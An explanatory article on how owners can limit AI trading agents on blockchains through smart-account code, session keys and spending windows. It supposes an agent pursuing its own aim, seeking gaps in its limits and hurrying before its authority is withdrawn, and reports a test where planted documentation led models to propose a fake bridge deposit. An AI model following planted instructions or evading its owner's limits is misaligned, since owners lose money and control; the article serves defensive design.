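# Enforcing the permissions of AI agents on blockchains and decentralised networks

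## What an agent can do on a blockchain and where its permissions are checked

A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances. Many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of it and add transactions one block at a time. Anyone who holds the right cryptographic key can move money on it. Since late 2024, some key holders have been AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions for someone. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) places such agents between analytical tools and trading parties because they can interpret goals, call external tools, negotiate with other agents and, in some settings, start payments.

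An agent's owner is the person or organisation whose authority it uses. Its scope is the set of actions the owner permits, including which contracts, functions, amounts and times. Enforcing a scope requires a person or program that can refuse actions outside it. A bank does this for its customers' accounts, but a public blockchain has no such party by default, so the owner has to add a check somewhere between the agent's decision and the ledger.

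### Keys, accounts and transactions

One secret number, the private key, controls an ordinary Ethereum account. According to the Ethereum project's guide *Ethereum accounts*, the private key signs transactions, and anyone can use a signature to confirm who sent a transaction, but nobody can work out the private key from the public key. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an account cannot run its own validation rules, so its holder cannot give an agent only part of the power over it, and an agent that gets the private key has full control.

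A transaction is a signed instruction. According to the companion guide *Transactions*, it specifies a receiving address, an amount, a fee limit and a running number (the nonce) that stops anyone from replaying it, and it can carry extra data. If the receiver is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that every node runs in the same way, the first four bytes of the data select one of the contract's functions and the rest supply its arguments. The signer therefore receives an order to swap some dollars as a string of hexadecimal digits. Approving such a string without being able to read it is called "blind signing".

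Contracts can hold money too. They have no private key and act only when a transaction reaches them. A smart account is a smart contract used as an account, so its code determines which transactions are authorised. For example, the code can accept a second key, called a session key, within a stated scope and period. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, an ordinary account can also point to contract code and behave like a smart account, but its original private key still works and can change or clear the pointer.

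### From the mempool to a final block

A submitted transaction first waits in the mempool, the public pool of transactions that are not yet in a block. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, January 2026) advises agents to treat the mempool as hostile, because other traders can read a pending order and get in ahead of it. Inclusion is the moment a transaction enters a block and changes the state that later transactions use. Ethereum can add a new block every 12 seconds.

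Finality comes later, at the point after which a block can no longer be replaced under the chain's security assumptions. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the work on making Ethereum's finality faster, calculates an average wait of 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. Validators, the nodes that vote on blocks, vote in rounds of 32 slots of 12 seconds each, and finality takes two rounds, so the minimum is 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. The average transaction arrives halfway through a round, which adds 192 seconds. Before finality, the network can still drop a block, though its transactions usually go back to the mempool and into another block. To undo a final block, attackers would need more than a third of all staked ether, and they would lose at least a third of the total stake in the process.

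The recipient of a transfer can spend the money as soon as a block includes the transfer. The sender cannot make the network drop that block, so the owner cannot use these 16 minutes to cancel the transfer.

Many agents work on rollups, where fees are lower. A rollup is a chain that executes transactions itself and records the results on a base chain such as Ethereum. An operator called the sequencer orders the transactions. According to Linea's *Transaction lifecycle*, the sequencer on the Linea rollup also builds and executes the blocks, and Ethereum provides finality. An agent on a rollup therefore gets a quick confirmation from the sequencer and a final one from the base chain later.

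### Alice's agent

For example, Alice owns a smart account holding 20,000 USDC (a dollar-pegged token). She allows her agent to swap up to 500 USDC a day on one named exchange for 30 days.

Xia and colleagues write a permission policy as a function P: A × T × S → {allow, deny}, whose inputs are an agent, a transaction and the current state of the chain. For Alice's agent, the policy allows a transaction only if it calls the swap function of the named exchange, the 30 days have not run out, and x + d ≤ 500, where x is the amount of the new swap and d is what the agent has already swapped that day. Both d and the date are part of the state, so the policy can allow a 400 USDC swap and deny an identical one later that day.

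Over the whole period, the permission lets the agent move up to 30 × 500 = 15,000 USDC, three quarters of the account. As long as the check works, the agent cannot move the other 5,000 USDC. With the master key, it could move all 20,000 USDC in one transaction.

15,000 USDC is the amount the agent may trade, and the loss will normally be far smaller, since each swap brings some other token back. But it is the right number to have in mind if nobody is watching. If Alice notices trouble on the third day and could cut the agent off at once, three daily allowances, or 1,500 USDC, would have been open to it. (In practice the cut-off takes time as well, because it has to travel through the same network.)

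### Where a swap can meet a refusal

Suppose the agent decides to swap 400 USDC for ether. The program around the model turns that decision into a function call, and can block the swap at this point. It has more information to use than any of the other checks, and can compare the order with Alice's instructions, simulate the outcome or ask her to confirm. But it runs on the same machine as the agent, so anyone who takes over the machine also controls the check.

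The signer, the component that holds the key, comes next. An owner can put it on separate hardware or with a separate service that signs only what is within the scope. A transaction needs a signature to be valid, and once it is signed, anybody who has a copy can submit it.

The transaction now passes through the mempool into a block, and the nodes run the code of Alice's account, which can check the key, the function, the amount and the date. This is the first check that also binds a thief who has stolen the agent's key and bypassed both the agent's software and the signer. Alqithami calls this benefit "bounded loss under compromise". The limit holds whatever has happened to the agent, provided the policy is complete and its code has no bugs.

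The exchange is a contract with its own conditions. A swap order usually states a minimum amount to receive, and if the price has moved too far to meet it, the exchange's code reverts the trade, which undoes every change the call has made. This protects Alice against a bad price but doesn't enforce her daily limit, because the exchange has no record of it.

The swap also has to move USDC, and token balances are stored in the token's own contract. If an issuer has kept the power to freeze balances, transfers to or from a frozen address fail. Some chains build freezing into the protocol. Algorand's *Overview*, for example, lists "Asset Freeze" among the protocol's eight transaction types. An issuer acts for its own reasons and doesn't know about Alice's 30 days, but a freeze can still help after a theft if the thief hasn't yet exchanged the token for another.

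Once the block is final, no one on this path can refuse the transactions in it, and reversals are very rare. In 2016, the Ethereum community changed the network's software to take back about $50 million that an attacker had drained from a fund called The DAO. It had time to do so only because the fund's code delayed withdrawals.

None of these checks can establish whether Alice wanted the trade. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, points out that the ledger will accept a hundred unintended transfers if the correct key has signed them. Yin's wallet system shows the user a preview of the wallet, chain, address, token and amount before it accesses a key. The paper proves that, under a stated set of faults, the system either carries out exactly the previewed action, exactly once, or does nothing. A person must still judge whether the preview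 matches the request, or a scope check must approximate that judgment when no person is present.

### The comparison with a web service

On an ordinary web service, a program identifies itself with an API key, a kind of password it sends with each request. The operator can disable the key so that the next request fails. The operator can often undo the previous request too, by restoring a file or refunding a charge.

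Alqithami contrasts such scoped keys with a blockchain's private key, which is a bearer asset, so whoever holds it has control. The survey's comparison is somewhat lopsided because its example of a web service is a weather endpoint, where there is nothing to reverse. A stockbroker is a fairer comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites July 2026 figures from Robinhood, whose customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by agents, with more than $100 million in them. These agents can place real orders under permissions attached to each account.

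The contrast with a broker is smaller, since a customer normally cannot reverse a completed stock trade at will either. But the broker stands between the agent and the market and can stop the next order immediately. Alice's smart account provides part of this control. Its code can limit what the agent's key can do and later stop accepting the key, but the instruction to stop is itself a transaction, which must wait to be included in a block like any other.

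### Five ways to connect an agent to a chain

How much of this applies to an agent depends on what it is allowed to do. Alqithami draws on 317 papers, systems and standards to sort the connections between agents and blockchains into five patterns, based on the agent's authority.

| Pattern | What the agent may do | What stands in its way | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Read-only analytics | Read chain data and report | It has no power to submit transactions | False or outdated data |
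| II. Simulation and intent generation | Draft and simulate a transaction | A human, who signs or declines | The human approves a harmful draft |
| III. Delegated execution | Execute within a scope | The smart account's code | Gaps or bugs in the policy |
| IV. Autonomous signing | Have transactions signed and submitted without approval of each one | The signing service and its rules | Compromise of the key or the agent |
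| V. Multi-agent workflows | Propose, verify or execute, depending on its role | A contract that requires a quorum of approvals | Collusion between the agents |

Pattern III, which includes Alice's agent, is the first in which an agent can execute transactions. In Pattern V, only the executor can do so, and only for proposals that have passed the vote. In the first two patterns, the agent cannot move anything alone, but people can still lose money if someone acts on a wrong report or approves a misleading draft.

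The survey presents the patterns in order of increasing risk, but that order is only a rough guide. It describes Pattern IV in one place as full authority under several layers of policy and in another as broad authority with few limits on single transactions, which are very different grants of authority. A badly written Pattern III policy can also be very permissive. If it names a permitted contract but not the permitted functions, the agent can call functions on that contract that nobody anticipated.

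Fewer agents execute transactions than are marketed as doing so. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started from 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and examined ten investment agents, using data up to November 2025. Three traded actively with pooled funds, two placed money in vaults and staking, which also counts as execution, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. The ten were hand-picked, so these proportions don't carry over to the whole market. Even for the four projects with public addresses, the researchers could not tell whether an agent or a human had started the transactions, because the chain records what an account did but not who decided it.

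Later cases are better documented. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that ran on the Qwen3 language model and traded users' real money on the Base chain. Yin reports 108 live operations across eight chains.

### What the limits have to withstand

The simplest threat is a mistake by the model or the code around it. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350* recounts the best-known example, in which a stranger on X asked a trading agent named Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $350. The agent sent 53 million of its own tokens, its entire holding, then worth around $250,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but got only some $40,000 because the market was thin. One onlooker guessed that the agent's software had misread the size of a number. *SoK* (2026), a review of the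 security of agents that handle payments, warns that agents can fail in this way, reasoning soundly about a trade but getting the transaction wrong because of an error in units or encoding.

A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss in that accident, but caps do less against small errors. In a case from Yin, a swap of 200 USDT (another dollar token) went through, but the software reported that it had failed, and the retry swapped another 200. Alice's daily cap of 500 would allow both swaps.

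The second threat is misleading input, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent reads for information. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku, ten wallet tasks each, six of which contained a trap. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake trading pool, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between chains) that the documentation recommended. According to its own account, Haiku also tried to follow two more traps, one of them a request to transfer ownership, but a filter in the surrounding software blocked the calls. Opus, the stronger model, therefore fell for one of the six traps and Haiku for three. The sample is very small, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. Alice's scope would block the bridge deposit even if the model were deceived,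 because the bridge isn't her named exchange.

A thief with a stolen key can use it without going through the model. Keys are sometimes stolen through the model, though, and *SoK* notes that planted instructions can lead an agent to reveal its credentials. A thief with the master key can take all 20,000 USDC, while one with a session key can take only what its scope still allows.

The host, meaning the machine the agent runs on together with its operator and other software, can also misbehave by feeding the agent false prices or swapping one transaction for another before signing. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists incidents outside blockchains that show how easily malicious code gets onto such machines. Users downloaded backdoored builds of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, about 47,000 times in the three hours the builds were available. The publisher of another package, postmark-mcp,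 put out 15 clean releases before adding code that stole email.

Finally, the agent may pursue an aim its owner did not set. Alqithami lists misgeneralisation and goal drift among the risks of autonomous signing, in which the agent takes technically valid but financially harmful actions without any attacker being involved. An error runs into a limit by accident, but an agent with its own aim could look for gaps in the limits. It would already have Alice's instructions and a working key, and could hurry if it expected her to withdraw its authority. A check inside the agent's own software then gives little protection, so Alice has to rely on the limits at the signer and in the account's code, provided the agent cannot change them.

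## How a smart account checks an agent's transaction

A limit in Alice's account only helps if every order from her agent must go through the code that enforces it. On Ethereum and many rollups, smart accounts usually ensure this with ERC-4337, a standard that lets them apply their own rules for accepting transactions. (ERCs are numbered standards for applications on Ethereum. EIPs, mentioned below, can change the Ethereum protocol.) Without changing the protocol, ERC-4337 adds a second kind of message, with its own mempool, on top of ordinary transactions.

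### The path of one swap

Suppose again that the agent decides to swap 400 USDC for ether. It fills in a UserOperation, which Ethereum's *ERC-4337* defines as a structure describing a transaction to send for a user. The main fields are the account, the call it should make, a nonce, the fee offered and limits on gas (Ethereum's unit of computing work). The agent signs a hash of the operation with its session key. The hash also covers the chain's ID and the address of the EntryPoint, the shared contract that processes these operations, so nobody can replay the signature on another chain or through another version of the EntryPoint.

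The operation then goes to a bundler, a node that packs operations from many accounts into one ordinary transaction. The bundler first simulates the account's validation code on its own machine, using the current state of the chain but changing nothing on it. If the code rejects the operation, the bundler drops it and returns an error. Otherwise the bundler adds it to the mempool, checks it again when choosing operations for a bundle, and checks the finished bundle before submitting it.

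The bundle calls one function of the EntryPoint, `handleOps`, which runs in two loops. In the first loop, the EntryPoint calls `validateUserOp` on each account in turn. Alice's account checks that the caller really is the EntryPoint, checks the signature and the session key's rules, and tops up its deposit if that doesn't cover the highest possible fee. It returns a code for a good or bad signature, plus the earliest and latest times at which the operation may run. The second loop makes the calls themselves, and only now does the order reach the exchange. After each call, the EntryPoint refunds what the account has overpaid. (It deducts a penalty of 10% on unused gas if at least 40,000 units are left over, because an operation that reserves space it doesn't need crowds out others.)

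The nonce has two parts, a 192-bit key and a 64-bit counter, so one account can run several independent queues. Alice can reserve a queue for administrative orders, so that an order to cut off the agent doesn't have to wait for the agent's own orders to be processed.

### Why some checks have to wait for execution

A bundler pays for the outer transaction and is reimbursed by the accounts whose operations it contains, so it needs to be sure that they will pay. According to Ethereum's *ERC-7562*, the network depends on every transaction in the mempool having a guaranteed fee. Ordinary accounts meet this requirement automatically, because their pending transactions can become invalid only if the account pays for another transaction. A smart account's code determines whether its operations are valid, so an attacker could write code that accepts thousands of operations in the simulation and rejects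 all of them in the block, leaving the bundlers unpaid for their work.

ERC-7562 therefore restricts what validation code can do. The code can't read the time, the block number or the gas price. It can use the account's own storage, but in other contracts it can access only entries tied to the account, such as the account's balance of a token. This means it normally can't read the current price on an exchange. Bundlers also cap validation at 500,000 gas. None of these restrictions apply to execution.

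The account can check most of Alice's conditions during validation. The operation contains the key, the target contract and the function, and the account's storage records whether she has revoked the key. For the 30-day limit, the code can return the expiry time, which the EntryPoint compares with the clock. The daily limit is harder to check at this stage because the code has to find out whether a new day has begun. The direct solution is to check it at execution. The account can also check a fixed daily limit during validation if the agent names the day in its operation. The code then checks that day's counter and returns the start and end of the day as the permitted time range.

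Where a check runs also determines who pays when it fails. If the operation fails in the simulation, nobody pays gas. If it passes the simulation but fails validation in the block, the bundler pays. If it fails at execution, Alice's account pays, or a paymaster (a contract that covers the gas) does. So an agent that keeps proposing swaps above a limit checked at execution can cost Alice ether, even though her USDC doesn't move.

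A thief with the session key could set a very high fee on purpose and collect it himself. Whoever signs the operation sets the fee, which goes to an address that the bundler picks, and anyone can act as a bundler. A limit of 500 USDC a day doesn't prevent this, so Alice needs a separate cap on fees, or very little ether in the account.

A thief can avoid the restrictions in ERC-7562 by submitting his own bundle, because bundlers enforce them off chain. He can't bypass the EntryPoint or the account's code, so any limit meant to hold against theft has to be in one of those two places.

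### Alice's rule as a formula and as code

Written out in full for the permission function P of Xia and colleagues, Alice's rule is a conjunction:

P = allow ⇔ key = K ∧ target = E ∧ function = swap ∧ x + d ≤ 500 ∧ t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + 30 days ∧ ¬revoked(K)

K is the session key, E the exchange, x the new amount, d the amount the agent has already swapped in the current window, t the present time and t₀ the start of the permission. The account refuses the transaction if any condition is false.

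On the other hand, the rule leaves open everything it doesn't mention. Many swap functions let the caller name the recipient of the purchased tokens. If Alice's rule doesn't cover that argument, the agent can send 500 USDC worth of ether to a stranger every day with all six conditions true. She needs a seventh condition: recipient = her own account. (A bad price is a different problem, and no condition in this list catches it.)

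Xia and colleagues also define what they call enforcement completeness for such a policy. If P denies a transaction, the transaction must not change any state, and this must hold even when the agent combines several transactions that are each permitted. They found no deployed system that fully achieves this. An ERC-4337 account that checks spending at execution can't meet the literal definition, because a refused swap still uses up a nonce and a fee. The weaker guarantee that matters to Alice is that no USDC leaves the account when P denies a transaction.

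In simplified pseudocode, her account could look like this:

```
validate(op):
    require caller == EntryPoint
    s = session of the key that signed op
    ok = s exists and s.revoked == false
         and op uses executeWithLimit
         and op.target == EXCHANGE and op.function == SWAP
         and op.recipient == this account
         and op.maximumFee <= FEE_CAP
    pay the EntryPoint what is missing
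    return ok, s.start, s.end

executeWithLimit(op):
    require caller == EntryPoint
    s = session of the key that signed op
    require s.revoked == false
    if a new window has begun: s.spent = 0
    require s.spent + op.amount <= 500
    s.spent = s.spent + op.amount
    call EXCHANGE.swap(op.amount, ...)
```

The exchange collects the USDC through a token allowance, a standing permission to take a stated amount of a token from the account. Alice sets the allowance herself with the master key, so the agent doesn't need the right to change it.

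The line about `executeWithLimit` is easy to leave out. An account usually has a general function for making calls, which receives the call but no information about who signed it. ERC-4337 offers an optional route that passes the whole operation, including the signature, to the execution code. If validation doesn't require that route, the agent can call the general function, which has no counter.

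Checking the counter in `validate` and updating it in `executeWithLimit` would also be a mistake, because all validations in a bundle run before the first execution. Two swaps of 500 USDC from the same account would both be checked against a counter of zero. Bundlers normally accept only one operation per account in a bundle, but this is another off-chain rule, which a thief running his own bundler can ignore. Revocation is checked a second time because an earlier operation in the bundle may have revoked the key after this one passed validation.

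### What "500 a day" means

The pseudocode doesn't specify when a new window begins. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can swap 500 USDC at 23:59 and another 500 at 00:01, so 1,000 USDC can leave in two minutes. With a rolling window, the code adds up everything from the past 24 hours before each swap, so the second swap fails.

The rolling window costs more because the account has to store a list of recent swaps and their times. A cheaper compromise is an allowance that refills steadily at 500 USDC per 24 hours, up to a maximum of 500. The account stores only two numbers, the amount left and the time of the last update, and this method prevents the burst at midnight. But an agent can still spend the full 500 at once and then spend the refill as it arrives, for a total of up to 1,000 USDC in 24 hours.

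| Type of limit | Most in two minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at midnight | 1,000 USDC | 1,000 USDC | 15,500 USDC |
| Rolling 24 hours | 500 USDC | 500 USDC | 15,000 USDC |
| Steady refill | about 501 USDC | 1,000 USDC | 15,500 USDC |

With a midnight reset, the total reaches 15,500 USDC because a 30-day period that starts at noon covers parts of 31 calendar days. If the period starts exactly at midnight, the total is 15,000 USDC.

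A limit's label may not match its type. Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account*, the documentation of an account contract for AI agents on the Starknet rollup, describes a 24-hour rolling window but also says the period resets after 86,400 seconds. That is a fixed window with a different starting time. If the first payment opens the window and the limit is 500 USDC, an agent can spend 1 USDC at noon on Monday, 499 at 11:59 a.m. on Tuesday and 500 at 12:01 p.m., for a total of 999 USDC in the last two minutes.

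### Standards for accounts and permissions

ERC-4337 specifies when an account runs its checks, but the account's own code determines what those checks are. Several other standards are intended to fill that gap, so that Alice doesn't need a custom-built contract and her agent can work with more than one wallet brand.

ERC-7579 divides an account into modules. Validators check authorisations, executors can make the account act, and fallback handlers answer calls to functions the account doesn't have. Alice could install a session-key validator without replacing the rest of her account. ERC-6900 is a similar, competing design, and ERC-7780 divides modules further by separating the policy from the component that checks signatures. ERC-7484 defines a registry through which third parties can vouch for a module's security.

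EIP-7702, part of the Pectra upgrade, lets an ordinary account point to contract code while keeping its address. According to Alchemy's *What is account abstraction*, it went live on 7 May 2025. The holder signs an authorisation, and Ethereum writes a marker and a contract address into the account's code field. Calls to the account then run that contract's code with the account's own balance and storage. The original key keeps its full power, so a session limit on the account restrains the agent but not anyone who obtains that key.

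Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 381,489 gas for creating a simple ERC-4337 account, about 18 times the 21,000 gas of a plain transfer. An EIP-7702 authorisation costs 25,000 gas. Both are one-off costs, but each later operation carries its share of the bundle's 21,000 gas, and under Ethereum's specification, bundlers add 50,000 for overhead. For an agent that makes one 500 USDC swap a day, these fees are a good reason to use a rollup with low fees.

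ERC-7715 defines how an application requests a permission from a wallet, and ERC-7710 gives smart contracts a common interface for delegating authority. Xia and colleagues note that ERC-7710 is among the few delegation standards to name AI agents as a use case. Neither standard addresses a delegate that behaves probabilistically, though it isn't obvious that they should, since the account's code checks an operation the same way whether a model, a script or a thief signed it.

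The Ethereum standard *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three on-chain registries, for agents' identities, their reputations and outside validation of their work. An entry helps someone find an agent and decide whether to trust it, but places no limit on what the agent can do. The entry is also a token that its owner can transfer. If a permission names the registry entry instead of a key, a buyer of the token may get the permission as well.

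*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) comes closest to what Alice wants. Its policy can be revoked and has fields for the agent's address, permitted actions, permitted and blocked contracts, a maximum value per transaction, an optional maximum per day, and start and end times. But both maximums are in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A USDC swap normally attaches no ether to the call, so its value is zero, which is within any limit. The 500 USDC appears only in the call's data, and a developer has to add code to read it. The permitted actions are plain words such as "swap", which the developer also has to match to actual functions.

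ERC-8196 also makes the account check a risk score before every action. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines the score, which draws on tests of an agent's code, website and wallet history, among other things. The ERC-8196 field for this check is called `minVerificationScore`, but it holds the highest score the account should accept, because lower scores mean lower risk. A developer who relies on the name could easily write the comparison backwards and admit only the riskier agents.

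ERC-8181's permissions are coarser. The proposal's own summary, *ERC-8181*, describes agents that own themselves: an agent's token owns an account, and that account controls the token. Ethernal's *The Agent That Owns Itself* lists six permission bits for executors, who act on such an agent's behalf: making calls, making delegatecalls (explained below), recording work on the chain, managing other executors, transferring assets and submitting signs of life. The bits can't specify an amount, a contract or a date, so they can't express Alice's rule.

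| Standard | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-4337 | Operations and validation | Review (May 2026) |
| EIP-7702 | Contract code for ordinary accounts | Final |
| ERC-7579 | Account modules | Draft (May 2026) |
| ERC-7710 | Delegation between contracts | Draft (May 2026) |
| ERC-7715 | Requests for permissions | Draft (May 2026) |
| ERC-8004 | Agent registries | Draft (May 2026) |
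| ERC-8126 | Risk scores for agents | Final |
| ERC-8196 | Policies for agents' wallets | Final |

Xia and colleagues classed 13 standards as specific to AI or agents. In May 2026, only two of these were Final, and no standard for delegation or permissions was. ERC-8126, which they listed as under review, has since become the third. ERC-8196 is also Final. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs*, a forum overview from August 2026, lists two more Drafts: ERC-8199, which gives the agent a wallet fully separate from its owner's, and ERC-8273, which requires a fresh attestation for each operation.

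I wouldn't read too much into these labels. A Final standard has a stable text, but that isn't evidence that its limits work or that anyone uses it, and many Drafts are already in use with real money.

Starknet needs no separate EntryPoint or bundler, because its accounts are contracts from the start, with one function for validation and another for execution. In Starknet Agentic's contract, the validation function checks the session key, the permitted contract, the spending limit and the expiry time, and the execution function updates the counters. A policy can name only one permitted contract and one token, and has no field for functions. The counters cover direct transfers and changes to allowances, but not swaps. If Alice set the allowance herself and limited the key to the exchange, the agent's swaps would not count towards the 500.

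### Ways around the check

The simplest failure is a permission that is wider than its owner realises. In Starknet Agentic's policy, a contract address of zero means any contract, and a token address of zero means no spending limit. A forgotten field also tends to contain zero, so an owner can grant these permissions by accident. Anyone who copies the documentation's example gives the agent's key access to every contract on the chain for 24 hours, with a limit of 1,000 STRK (Starknet's token). It would be safer for an empty field to permit nothing.

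A narrow permission can still fail if the account checks only the outer call. Many contracts have a function that accepts a list of further calls and carries them out one by one. A rule that permits this function permits whatever is on the list, unless the account's code unpacks and checks each entry.

The most dangerous nested call is one back to the account itself. ERC-4337 advises accounts to accept calls to their functions only from the EntryPoint and perhaps from the account itself, which lets an owner bundle several changes. If an account accepts its own calls and a session key can make it call any address, an agent can make the account call its own function for registering keys. The agent can then add a second key with no limits. The account's own address should therefore never be a permitted target for a session key.

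Delegatecall is even more dangerous. An ordinary call runs another contract's code on that contract's own storage, but a delegatecall runs it on the caller's storage and balance. Code that Alice's account runs this way could reset the spending counter, erase the record that a key has been revoked or install a new master key. Checking the amount beforehand doesn't help, because the code can do anything the account can. ERC-8181 is right to give delegatecall its own permission bit, and few agents will need it.

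The right to install modules gives an agent as much power as the master key, because the agent can add a validator that accepts every signature. The right to upgrade the account's code is just as broad, which is why some accounts put a time lock on upgrades.

Bugs can also defeat these checks. Xia and colleagues report on an audit by the security firm Quantstamp, which found two severe bugs in the session keys of a modular account. The first was in a spending check that ran before execution and assumed that nothing would change between several calls in one operation, so an agent could drain the account despite the limit. In Alice's case, a bug of this kind could let through 40 swaps of 500 USDC in a single operation, moving all 20,000 USDC, because the check would treat each swap as the first of the day. The second bug miscalculated storage locations, so all session keys shared the same permissions.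 A key meant for small swaps would then have had the rights of the most powerful key.

Both bugs arose where pieces of code interacted, which is where modular accounts are weakest. Xia and colleagues know of no formal verification tool that can prove properties of a combination of permission modules. They also mention a 2020 evaluation in which about 10% of wallet contracts were vulnerable, but those contracts predate ERC-4337, so the figure is probably a poor guide to today's accounts.

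The design of ERC-4337 creates two further risks. First, if an upgrade changes the layout of an account's storage, the new code can misread an old entry, for example by treating a date as a spending limit. Second, an authorisation kept in transient storage, which Ethereum clears at the end of each transaction, can last too long. A bundle combines operations from many accounts in one transaction, so the authorisation remains until the last operation has finished. ERC-4337 therefore requires accounts to clear such entries themselves if they use them for access control. This matters for ERC-8273, which keeps its attestations in transient storage and relies on the end of the transaction to remove them.

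### EIP-7702 and ERC-4337 together

In the worst case, an attacker controls the code that checks an account's transactions. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this can happen. The account's holder only has to sign one EIP-7702 authorisation carelessly. The authorisation consists of a chain number, a contract address, a nonce and a signature, with no expiry date, spending limit or list of permitted functions. Many wallets don't display it, and Ethereum keeps the account's new pointer to the contract even if the rest of the transaction fails.

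The researchers tried this on a local test network, with a victim's account holding 10,000 test ether and 2,000 tokens. They pointed the account to a contract whose code empties any account that runs it. When the victim sent 0.1 ether to its own address, the code took all the tokens and nearly all the ether. The attacker collected the rest with an empty call. Later, an unrelated contract paid 0.1 ether into the account, and the code forwarded that too.

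ERC-4337 adds more ways to trigger the malicious code. The account now looks like a smart account, so an attacker can submit operations in its name, and the code can approve any signature. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's direct call had already worked without ERC-4337. This undercuts their argument that ERC-4337 frees the attacker from waiting for the victim or another contract to make a call. ERC-4337 mainly helps the attacker by making the theft look like routine traffic and possibly letting a paymaster cover the gas.

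They also warn that the code can run during validation, before a bundler has accepted the bundle. Running it in a simulation moves no money. ERC-7562 also forbids validation code from sending ether to anyone but the EntryPoint, so a bundler that follows that rule would drop the operation. Their one example of the combined route on a live network moved a single wei, which shows that the route works but isn't a case of theft.

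However, theft through the EIP-7702 pointer alone is well documented. Qi and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 events involving over 26,000 addresses and found that a few families of crime-linked contracts dominated. *Who Swept My ETH?* (2026) examines "sweeper" contracts, which send the attacker any incoming ether along with whatever is already in the account.

An authorisation can also be valid on every chain if its chain number is zero. In another test, one such signature was enough to empty the victim's accounts on three local chains. Nonces offer some protection, because the nonce in the authorisation has to match the account's current nonce on each chain. They matched in the test, but an account used more on one chain than on another would have different nonces. Qi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that nonces offer no real protection here, although an attacker could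 still wait for the account's lower nonce to reach the one in the authorisation.

If Alice uses EIP-7702, her agent can't redirect her account to different code with its session key, because only the account's original key can sign that authorisation. A UserOperation can include the address of the code it is meant to run. Without that address, an operation signed under one policy contract may execute under another. The setup function also has to reject calls from outsiders and run only once, or somebody else could set up the account with their own keys.

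As a defence, Qi and colleagues propose that bundlers reject operations aimed at any account with an EIP-7702 pointer, but this would also block the legitimate EIP-7702 accounts that ERC-4337 supports. A milder version would admit accounts whose code has the expected interface, but an attacker can write code with that interface too. They also propose adding an expiry date and a scope to the authorisation itself. This would address the underlying weakness, but only a change to Ethereum's protocol could make every node enforce it.

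## Losses that stay within the permissions

An account with no bugs and a session key with narrow permissions can still lose most of its money. The account's code checks who signed a call, which function it uses, how much it spends and when. Whether the call harms the owner also depends on other facts, such as the price, who is on the other side of the trade and what somebody told the agent beforehand. A rule can cover some of these facts if the owner anticipates them, but others are never recorded on the chain, so the code can't check them.

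In *Valid Signature, Wrong Intent*, an essay on Ethernal's blog, Antoine (2026) distinguishes whether the authorisation was valid from whether the agent did what its owner meant. Current standards prove only that the authorisation was valid.

### A worthless price

None of the seven conditions in Alice's rule restricts which token the agent buys or at what price. The agent can therefore swap 500 USDC for a nearly worthless token or for almost no ether. The key, exchange, function, amount and date are all correct, and the proceeds arrive in Alice's account as required. If the agent does this every day, she can lose up to 15,000 USDC over the 30 days without the agent breaking the rule.

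When an agent trades at an absurd price, the money it loses goes to the other party in the trade. A thief who can steer the agent can therefore steal from it by taking the other side of such a trade, without being a permitted recipient.

Suppose Alice also requires the proceeds to be within 1% of a reference price. If the agent pays x USDC and receives q ether, and r is the reference price of ether in USDC, the new condition is:

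q · r ≥ 0.99 · x

The most she can lose on a 500 USDC swap is now 5 USDC, or 150 USDC over the 30 days. (Gas comes on top, even for refused swaps, because the account has to check this condition at execution.)

The 1% applies to each trade, so the total loss grows with turnover. If Alice also lets the agent sell ether back on the same terms, without counting those sales towards the daily limit, a swap of 500 USDC can return ether worth 495 USDC, and selling that ether can return 490.05 USDC. One round trip a day would lose up to 298.50 USDC over the month, about twice the intended maximum. Counting both purchases and sales towards the daily limit of 500 USDC brings the maximum back to 150 USDC.

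### What the reference price adds to the risk

These figures are correct only if the reference price, r, matches the market price, m. In general, the condition guarantees Alice ether worth at least 495 · m/r at the market price, so she can lose up to 500 − 495 · m/r on each swap.

| Reference price | Most she can lose per swap | Over 30 days | Swaps at the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 USDC | 150 USDC | Pass |
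| 5% too high | 28.57 USDC | 857 USDC | Pass |
| Twice the market price | 252.50 USDC | 7,575 USDC | Pass |
| 100 times the market price | 495.05 USDC | 14,851.50 USDC | Pass |
| 5% too low | None | None | Fail |

A reference price more than 1% too low blocks every swap at the market price, but this costs little beyond gas. A reference price that is too high gives no warning, because honest swaps still go through. Anyone who can set the reference price can make nearly the whole 15,000 USDC loss possible again, or stop the agent from trading.

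The exchange's own current price is the easiest reference to use and also the worst. A large trade can briefly move that price, and if the agent is trading in the same market, the check compares the distorted price with itself. Softstack's *May 2026 Protocol Engineering Recap* (2026) cites reports by the security firm BlockSec that list manipulated spot prices among the root causes of that month's exploits.

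An average price over, for example, the last half hour is harder to manipulate, because an attacker has to hold the price away from the market while other people trade against him. But the average lags behind the market. If ether drops sharply within a few minutes, the average is too high for a while, so Alice's protection is weakest when prices are moving fastest.

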